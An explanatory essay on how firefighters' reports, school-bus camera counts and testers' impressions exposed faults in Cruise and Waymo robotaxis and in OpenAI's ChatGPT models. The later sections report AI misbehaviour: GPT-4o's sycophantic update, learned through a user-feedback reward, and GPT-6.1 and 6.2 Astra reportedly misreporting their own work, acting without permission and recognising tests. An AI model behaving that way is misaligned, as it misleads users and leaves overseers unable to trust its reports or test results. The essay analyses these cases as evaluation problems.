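San Francisco wanted the CPUC to collect data on unplanned stops and, rather than ban the cars, let fleets grow in steps, for example from 100 cars to 200 and then 400. It also wanted the cars kept out of the city centre and the rush hour until a company had gone several months without significant disruption. The decision belonged to the state. A human driver who fails to give way to a fire engine pays a $490 fine, but the city could not ticket driverless cars for moving violations because California's procedure required a driver to sign the notice.

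The companies relied on their crash records. Cruise had reported five collisions under its commercial driverless permit since June 2022, none with injuries. Waymo said its cars had not hit a pedestrian or cyclist in their first million driverless miles, according to *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo To Turn Over Safety Data* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2023). When the CPUC postponed its vote earlier that summer, both companies argued that delay endangered people on the roads, according to *CPUC delays vote on expanding autonomous cars in San Francisco* (ABC7 News). Organisations for blind and disabled people were among the many that wrote in support of Cruise's application.

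Cruise argued that stopping is safe when a car is unsure what to do. The city replied that a stop is not safe if the car's own driving created the danger. Waymo pointed out that it had trained more than 900 of the city's police officers and firefighters to deal with its cars. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told the hearing, "It is not our job to babysit their vehicles." Fire officials found it burdensome to learn each company's system separately, and thought the cars needed training more than firefighters did.

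Cruise objected mainly on legal grounds. It argued that the CPUC had already decided what an applicant must show, that the city was trying to reopen that decision, and that the DMV was responsible for regulating the cars' technical performance.

The CPUC largely agreed, and on 10 August it approved both companies' expansion with no limit on hours, area or fleet size. CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023) explains that, under the commission's 2020 rules, an applicant needed the DMV's approval and a complete and reasonable plan for protecting passengers. The rules set no standard for the cars' performance, and Cruise met the requirements that existed. The CPUC accepted that blocked fire engines were a hazard and that near misses might be "important leading indicators". But it described the incidents the city cited as "anecdotes" that were not robust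 enough to change its conclusions, and invited the city to help design better data collection.

The CPUC also rejected San Francisco's estimate that Cruise's cars were involved in injury crashes at a much higher rate than human drivers. The city had based this estimate on six months of operation and about 790,000 miles. The CPUC objected to scaling up from so few miles and to comparing the result with a national average that includes motorways and country roads. It also thought the city had not properly considered who was to blame for each collision.

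This criticism was sound, but the cars had also driven too few miles to support the claim that they were saving lives. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University whom the city cited, noted that human drivers in America travel 100 million miles or more for each death. A driverless fleet with a true rate of 3 deaths per million miles, about 300 times the human rate, would still have a 5% chance of covering 1 million miles without killing anyone (e^−3 ≈ 0.05). A million miles without a death is therefore enough to rule out a catastrophically dangerous car, but not to show that a car is safer than a human driver.

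Unplanned stops are far more common than deaths, so calculating a useful rate for them takes far fewer miles of driving. As an illustration, 92 stops in 800,000 miles would be one every 8,700 miles. If witnesses had reported only a fifth of the stops, the true rate would be one every 1,700 miles. The companies could have supplied the missing totals for stops and miles, but the CPUC had never required them to publish either.

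The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) faulted the city for lacking data that only the companies held and that the CPUC's own rules did not require them to report. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma said the commission lacked the information to judge how the cars affected emergency crews. The firefighters' reports could not show how dangerous the cars were overall, but they were ample grounds for a narrower condition, such as requiring the companies to report every obstruction while they expanded. The CPUC left this to a separate rulemaking, which took more than a year.

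### The crashes that changed Cruise's fortunes

The day after the vote, ten Cruise cars stalled on three streets in the North Beach district. Cruise blamed poor connections between the cars and its remote staff during a music festival more than four miles away. The city asked the CPUC to suspend its approval.

The first real restriction came on 18 August, when the DMV asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after a Cruise car and a fire truck collided, injuring the car's passenger. Cruise agreed. On 2 October another Cruise car struck a pedestrian, dragged her and pinned her until rescuers arrived. California withdrew Cruise's driverless permits, and the company later ceased operations.

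This outcome should not be credited to the firefighters' reports. The collision with the fire truck was close to what the firefighters had warned about, but the DMV acted on the crash, and officials already monitored collisions. The pedestrian's injuries were unrelated to blocked fire engines. Waymo, which appears in about a third of the firefighters' incidents, kept its permits and expanded.

The reports probably did contribute to smaller changes. By October 2023 the city's emergency department was sending the companies electronic notices of active fires and the distance to keep from them, and both companies said they had improved their software. The SFCTA thought it was too early to tell whether this was working. Representatives Nancy Pelosi and Kevin Mullin cited the fire department's figures when they asked NHTSA to collect data on interference with emergency crews.

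### Interference in 2026

California now collects some of the data that San Francisco wanted, but the public sees little of it. Since January 2025 the CPUC has required companies to report stoppages and the obstructions they cause, along with more detail on miles driven. The SFCTA found in 2025 that companies had heavily redacted the first reports, and that the CPUC had left some requests for confidentiality undecided for more than three years. NHTSA's standing order still covered collisions but not obstructed emergency crews. Nobody outside the companies and the CPUC can therefore calculate how often interference happens.

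In July 2026, after complaints from first responders that spring, NHTSA said it had identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution from the manufacturers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). San Francisco's fire officers had reached much the same conclusion in 2023.

California's Assembly Bill 1777, which also took effect that month, lets police send a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. This partly closes the gap the city had complained about. When officials send an electronic warning about an emergency area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The police notices should create an official record of some obstructions, but only when an officer sees a violation and has time to write it up.

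The fire department still keeps its own reports. In ABC7 News' *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), department spokesman Mariano Elias says it has 31 internal documents, which a deputy chief collects and takes to meetings with the companies. He describes Waymo cars that detect the siren and stop, nose to nose with the fire engine. Firefighters can scan a code on the car to report a problem, but he says this works only some of the time.

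The mayor, Daniel Lurie, says the companies have improved. The 31 documents are fewer than the nearly 60 reports of 2023, but Elias did not say what period they cover, and crews may have stopped reporting events that now seem routine. Driverless trips in San Francisco rose from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024, and Waymo stopped disclosing local trip numbers in 2025. If reports fell while trips multiplied, the cars have improved a great deal, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

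Connie Chan, a member of the city's governing board, is preparing a law that would charge companies when their cars impede an emergency response or trigger a false emergency call. The city would need a record of each event to send a bill, and the fire department's reports are the obvious source. The fees would give firefighters a stronger reason to file reports and companies a stronger reason to dispute them. Although a report containing only "Cruise vehicle, no plate" was enough to warn a deputy chief, the city would need more detail to collect a fee.

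## Austin school district's count of robotaxis passing school buses

San Francisco's records depended on firefighters noticing a driverless car in their way and finding time to write about it. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses filmed Waymo's cars illegally passing them, but nobody noticed the pattern in the first weeks of the 2025–26 school year. The school district started counting the violations after an incident in another city, and two federal agencies later used its figures.

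Texas drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. A stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down its far side while children were getting off. Someone filmed it on a phone. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. Its announcement, *ODI Resume* (2025), lists only this incident and gives a media report as the source. The car hit nobody, so the rules on reporting collisions did not cover the incident. NHTSA thought there had very probably been others, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

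### Searching the footage

The Atlanta incident prompted the Austin Independent School District to check its bus videos. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police force, said bus drivers had not told the district anything about Waymo cars, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Staff discovered the problem only when they reviewed the footage.

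Pickford did not explain why the bus drivers, who might be expected to notice trouble first, were silent, but the district's figures suggest a reason. The district has 519 buses with cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and by mid-January it had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars. Even if each involved a different bus, fewer than 1 driver in 20 would have seen one. Over the same months the district issued more than 7,000 tickets to vehicles of all kinds, or about 13 per bus. A driver who saw a robotaxi go past was seeing something that human motorists often did, and knew that a camera was recording it. No bus driver in Austin could have noticed a pattern the way an anaesthetist at Bristol could, by being present at many operations.

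The district had installed the cameras to fine motorists. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* dates them to 2016, while School Transportation News says the current system, run by the company BusPatrol, dates from 2024. Software flags possible violations, BusPatrol's staff discard the doubtful ones, and district police decide which of the rest were illegal. The police then mail a ticket to the vehicle's registered owner, so they can issue one even when the car has no driver.

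The district's official system was therefore already processing Waymo's violations, but one ticket at a time. In October the district counted all the tickets issued to Waymo. This gave it an unofficial tally of a robotaxi fault, drawn from records it kept for another purpose.

### From 12 violations to a recall

| Date | Event | District's total |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | The district asks Waymo to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in fines | 12 |
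| 5–17 November | Waymo installs new software in its cars | |
| 20 November | The district demands that Waymo keep its cars off the road when school buses are busiest | 19 |
| 3 December | NHTSA sends Waymo detailed questions | 20 |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles | |
| 14 January 2026 | The district announces its new total | 24 |
| 23 January | The National Transportation Safety Board opens an investigation | |

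In its letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) said Waymo's cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week. One car had driven past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district wanted Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, and Pickford said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

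Four days after the letter, Tanya Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo. She cited the 19 incidents and asked whether the company would pause, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the fault. The company had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking the bus and drove on.

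Waymo discovered this fault itself. Its monitoring picked up an incident on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. A safety committee approved their repair on 30 October, only a day after the district's first letter, which was too soon for the letter to have prompted the work. The district's count probably had more influence on the recall. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December, eight days after Topka had asked about one.

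### Why the count was hard to dismiss

California regulators called the San Francisco fire department's accounts of its encounters with driverless cars anecdotes, but nobody in authority said that about Austin's count. Anyone who doubted an entry could watch the video instead of relying on a busy person's memory. The district also didn't have to argue about what counted as an incident, because state law defined the violation and police had applied the same definition to thousands of human drivers.

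The phone video from Atlanta was easier for Waymo to contest. The company said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there. In Austin, Waymo accepted that its cars had passed the buses but argued that they had done so cautiously when nobody was in their path. That is hard to reconcile with the video of the student in the road. However, children were visible in only seven of the first 22 recordings, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*, so most of them did not show a child at immediate risk.

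Each entry was also dated, so outsiders could compare the violations with Waymo's software releases. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The district had recorded 19 violations by 14 November, and Waymo's recall report does not explain the other seven. Some may have happened before the cars had the faulty software, since the district's videos begin on 19 August, about a month before most cars had it. Others may have had a different cause, which the repair might not have fixed. The recall concerned cars that slowed or stopped and then moved off, but NewsNation describes some that did not stop at all and others that passed the bus's first stop arm before stopping beside the bus.

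### Testing the repair

The district kept counting violations after Waymo said it had dealt with the problem. In its November letter, the district concluded prematurely that the new software was "clearly not working", because five violations had followed a reassuring letter from Waymo on 5 November. Waymo installed the software between 5 and 17 November, and the last of the five violations took place on 14 November, so some or all of the cars involved may still have been running the old version. The district had good reason to feel misled by Waymo's letter, but it could not tell from these five cases whether the new software worked.

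On 1 December a Waymo car passed a school bus that had been standing with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two of its cars. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reported three more violations later that month and another on 12 January. The December recall formally recorded software that every car already had, but news reports often described these violations as happening after both an update and a recall, as if they were two separate fixes.

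The five violations showed that the problem persisted, but they were too few to show whether it had become less common, as Waymo maintained in claiming "material improvement". Excluding holidays, there were about five weeks of school between 18 November and 12 January. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, the district would have expected seven or eight violations, but it would still have seen five or fewer about a quarter of the time. Five would also be unsurprising if the repair had halved the rate.

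### The bus on East Oltorf Street

The 12 January violation shows how much a video can leave out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on a road with two lanes in each direction and no central barrier. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who can advise a driverless car from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the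 car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people.

The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is overstated, because the board has not yet determined the cause. The assistant's answer was wrong, but investigators have yet to establish what the assistant could see and why the car relied on the reply when its own cameras were pointing at the bus.

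On the bus's video, this incident would look much like the fault Waymo had repaired, in which a car stops, waits and then leaves too soon. The cause was quite different, but only the company's records of the exchange with its assistant could show that. The new software may have worked as intended that morning. The district was right to count the violation, since the danger to children was the same, but the count doesn't show which part of the system failed. NHTSA (2025) had asked Waymo on 3 December, among other questions, to explain what its remote assistants do when a car meets a school bus.

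### Robotaxis and human drivers

Waymo's 24 violations made up about 0.3% of the district's 7,000 tickets, which Pickford conceded looked like "a small drop in the bucket". That share is little help in judging whether robotaxis are better or worse than human drivers, because it depends on how many robotaxis are on the road. If about 1 in 290 of the vehicles that meet a stopped bus are Waymo's, its cars break the law as often as other vehicles do. If only 1 in 1,000 are Waymo's, its cars would have received about 7 tickets at the same rate as other vehicles, so 24 is more than three times the expected number. If 1 in 100 are, the expected number is about 70, and 24 is only about a third of that.

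A fair comparison of robotaxis and human drivers requires counting how many vehicles in each group came up to a bus with its stop arm out and had room to pass it, which excludes cars stuck behind another stopped car. Both groups should also be driving on the same routes at the same hours. Waymo can count its encounters from its own data, and NHTSA asked for the figure for every vehicle, but the company has told the public only that its cars safely handle "thousands" of school bus encounters a week nationwide. For human drivers, the district would have to review a sample of full recordings and count the vehicles that stopped, because its ticketing system keeps records only of those that didn't.

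Pickford also said that about 98% of people ticketed in the first semester did not receive another ticket, while Waymo kept reoffending. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems that drivers learned from their tickets, because second tickets are rare anyway. If 7,000 tickets fell at random on 350,000 drivers who never changed their behaviour, about 98% of those fined would still avoid a second. Waymo, meanwhile, received the tickets for its entire fleet. Pickford does have a point about shared software. Correcting a motorist makes only one car safer, whereas Waymo can correct all its cars at once, though a fault can spread through them just as quickly.

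The total for human drivers is also uncertain. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that violations had fallen from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000. But district police had posted more than 6,700 tickets between August and early December alone, a pace that would easily pass 10,000 in a full year. The apparent fall may come from comparing part of a year with a whole one. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, congratulated the district on the reduction.

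Peña also said there that Waymo was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board had looked at how often people pass buses illegally, but the company did not publish the comparison. Waymo's other claims are about crashes. It says its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, and none of the Austin violations led to a collision. Independent research supports the general claim that its cars crash less often. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research body funded by American insurers, reports a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

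A car can have an excellent crash record and still pass school buses too often, because most illegal passes hurt nobody. But the comparison with human drivers matters for the district's demand that Waymo stop operating during school hours, because some of Waymo's passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. If those drivers pass buses more often than Waymo's cars do, a pause would have made children slightly less safe. Only Waymo could have supported this argument with figures, and the district had no reason to accept it until Waymo did.

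### The count in late 2026

The district reported a further violation on 25 March 2026, and the NTSB added it to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. The board had expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months, which would put its findings in early 2027. Atlanta's schools had also recorded violations, nine since May 2025, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

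In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a repair was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the new software, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Of the Austin violations with public dates, 19 happened before that point and only seven after. If NHTSA counted all 19, it must know of at least 20 later ones, most of them not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a news site's reading of the filing, says the agency is keeping the total confidential and lists only eight citations from Austin separately.

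Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. At the autumn 2025 rate, Austin's buses alone would have recorded about 30 violations in the roughly 20 weeks of school since then. If the district confirms Waymo's statement, it will be good evidence that the cars have changed, because Austin's cameras record every stop. In a city that relied on witnesses, an absence of reports might mean only that people had stopped reporting.

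## Testers' impressions and word counts at OpenAI

Austin's school district could count Waymo's violations because state law already defined what a violation was. OpenAI staff who tested a new version of ChatGPT in April 2025 had no such definition. Some felt its behaviour was slightly wrong, but the measurements looked good and the company released it. Seven months later, an OpenAI researcher noticed ChatGPT mentioning goblins. Colleagues were able to count the mentions immediately, but the count did not lead to action either.

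### The flattering update

An AI model is sycophantic when its answers please users at the expense of accuracy or of the users' own interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the New York Times article that reported this exchange, followed interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

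OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, complaints had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Even a few days mattered because, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The fault came from training. OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning, combining several reward signals that each score a different quality of an answer, such as whether it is correct, safe or popular with users. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer.

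An invented example shows how this could tip the balance. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The main signal favours candour, and the user-feedback signal favours flattery:

| | Main score | User-feedback score | Total if feedback counts for 20% | Total if feedback counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
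| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training makes candid answers more likely at 20% and flattering ones more likely at 40%, even though the main signal is unchanged. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes something similar happened, and that the update weakened the influence of the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also added fresher data and changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

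Users' ratings are a poor guide to candour because the person rating a reply is usually the one who asked the question. Someone who has just described their own business plan, for example, is not a neutral judge of the reply. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), who writes about language model training, cites the researcher John Schulman's view that having users rate replies to their own questions probably produces sycophancy.

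### What the release checks found

OpenAI put each new version through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
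| Small user trials | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small share of users | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing | Open-ended conversations with experienced staff | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

Staff called the hands-on testing "vibe checks". It was an established step in the release process and therefore part of the official monitoring. A model that failed a safety test could not be released, but if experienced testers disliked how a model behaved, managers could take their view into account or override it.

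Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that the new version did too much to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees told them the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

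Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves and the formal review recorded only a concern about tone. Employees may also remember their warnings as more specific than they were, while the company has an interest in describing a warning it overrode as vague. The difference matters because staff can build a test in a few days if testers report excessive praise, but nobody can build one if they report only that the model feels off.

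None of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy, although avoiding it was a goal in the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but had not added that work to its release checks. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, hoped the company would now test for every goal in the Model Spec, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

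Managers therefore had to weigh several good results against the testers' impression. OpenAI says it launched the model because users in the trial had responded well, and that this was "the wrong call". The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs-up ratings to help judge it. A model that has learned to earn these ratings through flattery will do well on a test that counts them. Hands-on testing was the only check that relied on people asking whether the model's behaviour was right, rather than whether they enjoyed it. The software developer Simon Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and user trials over those testers (Willison, 2025).

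A trial that compares a new version with the current one can also miss a problem they share. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Those updates included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. That March, he and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. The April update was in use for only a few days, so withdrawing it could not have fixed a problem that lasted through the spring and summer.

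### The goblins

In November 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, and users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff began to check the model for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers asked them to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

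The researcher noticed the words by chance, outside any formal test, and the official check quickly confirmed that they had become more common. But staff did not find the numbers especially alarming and took the matter no further for months. OpenAI's account gives only percentages, and a rise of 175% can take a word from 4 answers in 100,000 to 11, or from 4 in 100 to 11. Users might never notice the first change but would soon tire of the second. A single "little goblin" does no harm and may even be charming, so if the word was still rare, it was reasonable to worry about other things first.

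The count also showed how often the word appeared but not why. In March 2026 staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked where in ChatGPT the goblin mentions occurred. One of the personalities users could choose, "Nerdy", had instructions that called for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

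Instructions to be playful could explain some of this, so OpenAI also examined the training. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

That signal applied only when the model was training with the Nerdy instructions, but the goblins also appeared without them. As mentions rose under the Nerdy instructions, they rose by almost the same proportion in answers without them. If Nerdy answers went from 10 goblins per 1,000 to 30, for example, ordinary answers might go from 0.1 to nearly 0.3. OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop:

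1. The reward signal gives high scores to playful answers, some of which mention goblins.
2. Training makes the model more likely to mention goblins.
3. Staff reuse some of the model's answers as examples for later training.
4. The model learns the habit from those examples, which need not carry the Nerdy instructions.

A search of the training examples for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, which supported the last two steps. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, which shows that a word count is only a proxy for a verbal habit. The most direct test would have been to train a second model without the Nerdy reward and see whether the goblins disappeared. OpenAI reports no such experiment, but the evidence it gives fits together well.

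OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit. If staff had broken down the November count by personality, they might have found the cause in time to keep the habit out of GPT-5.5. This habit did little harm, but a more harmful one could spread between models in the same way.

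### Turning an impression into a number

In April 2025, the testers were uneasy about something serious that they could not readily measure. Managers overrode them because there was no number to set against the good results. The researcher could easily count uses of the word "goblin", but these were trivial, and managers had no reason to think they were doing harm. How easily staff can count a problem does not show how much it matters, so a company that acts only on what it can count will tend to deal with trivial problems before serious ones that are hard to measure.

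Testers could have counted sycophancy, however. Suppose they had written 200 questions in which a user proposes a bad plan, and put them to both the old and the new version. If the old version praised 40 of the plans and the new one praised 80, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 10,000 times. Staff would first have had to agree on what counted as undue praise. They would also have needed to consider the old version's 40 as well as the increase, because the old version was already too flattering.

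That summer, OpenAI staff similarly collected conversations typical of real use and scored the model's answers for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for its replacement, gpt-5-main, where lower is better. In early trials, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users.

OpenAI had also used the sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. This probably helped make the model less sycophantic, but it weakens the score as evidence, since the model may have learned to flatter in ways the score doesn't measure. Hands-on testers are still useful after a measurement exists because they may notice what it leaves out.

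Adler also doubts that a test would have been enough. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), he agrees that OpenAI should have had one, but asks what it would have shown and whether restoring the earlier version had solved the problem.

### False alarms

If testers could block a release because a model felt wrong, they might block many good ones. Lambert points out that strange models are common in AI development and that testers struggle to say what is wrong with them. People can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. He estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before a release, and that most looked good for the April update. He sympathizes with researchers who trust what they can measure, but he thinks OpenAI made the wrong choice, and quotes Jeff Bezos's remark that when data and anecdotes disagree, "the anecdotes are usually right".

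Neither Lambert nor OpenAI gives a false alarm rate. The April warning became public because the update went badly. Testers may have had the same feeling about several earlier versions that caused no trouble, and nobody would have written a post-mortem about those. This selection effect could make the testers' judgement look better than it is.

The harm from false alarms also depends on how the company responds to warnings. Suppose testers try 50 versions, 5 of which have a serious fault. They sense a problem in 4 of those 5, but also in 9 of the 45 sound versions. If every warning blocks a release, the company loses 9 sound versions to stop 4 faulty ones. If a warning instead leads to a week of targeted testing, which confirms 3 of the 4 real faults and clears 8 of the 9 sound versions, the company stops 3 faulty versions and loses only 1 sound one.

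OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so investigating each one for a week would have added a manageable delay of five weeks in total. The risk of false alarms is a good reason not to give each tester a veto, but it does not justify releasing a model before anyone has found out what the testers were reacting to.

OpenAI could also measure how well its testers predict problems. If testers wrote down before each release what they expected to go wrong and how confident they were, the company could compare these predictions with what happened. After a dozen releases, it would have a rough idea of how much weight to give a tester's bad feeling and which testers to listen to.

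### The promise to block releases

In its May 2025 post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would do so based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even if user trials looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early.

OpenAI then developed measurements for several of these concerns. Besides the sycophancy score, it introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance that October, as its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* shows. More than 170 mental health experts had helped the company improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

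The goblins in GPT-5.5 were a small test of the promise. Employees noticed the strange behaviour before the release, and OpenAI added an instruction to deal with it instead of holding back the model. That was sensible, because the habit was harmless and the company already knew its cause.

A much more important case came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, says the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help but did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. It was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and it sometimes continued a task without asking permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain,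 OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the company's standard.

The decision shows that OpenAI will now give up a capable model because of how it behaves, which it failed to do with GPT-4o. It announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it had previously launched products. But poor test results supported the researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. With GPT-4o in April 2025, the test results were good and only the testers were uneasy, and OpenAI has not publicly described blocking a release in that situation.

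OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, according to its system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This resembles the dishonesty about its own actions that had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra, so a decline on one such measure does not automatically block a release.

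The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test scores will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. Employees who use the model for their own work may then notice faults that the prepared tests miss. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the release, describes internal use as a stage at which the company tests alignment and closely monitors behaviour. Employees' impressions from that stage will become more useful as models get better at recognising tests, provided that someone is required to investigate those impressions before the release.

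## A developer team's logs of decline in Claude Code

OpenAI released a flattering model in April 2025 because its test results were good and its testers had only an uneasy feeling that something was wrong. A year later, customers of its competitor Anthropic had a similar feeling about Claude Code, an agent that writes software. One engineering team had records it could use to check that feeling.

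A programmer gives Claude Code a task in ordinary language. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands, and each of these actions is a tool call. It may also produce "thinking", text in which the model works out what to do next. Claude Code stores each session in a file on the user's computer, so Anthropic's customers had a detailed record of what the agent had done for them, while Anthropic had its evaluations and usage data.

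On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, posted an analysis of such files on Claude Code's public page for reporting faults, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. She wrote in the title that Claude Code had been "unusable for complex engineering tasks" since its February updates. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* explains that she posted under a username and that a link on LinkedIn tied the account to her.

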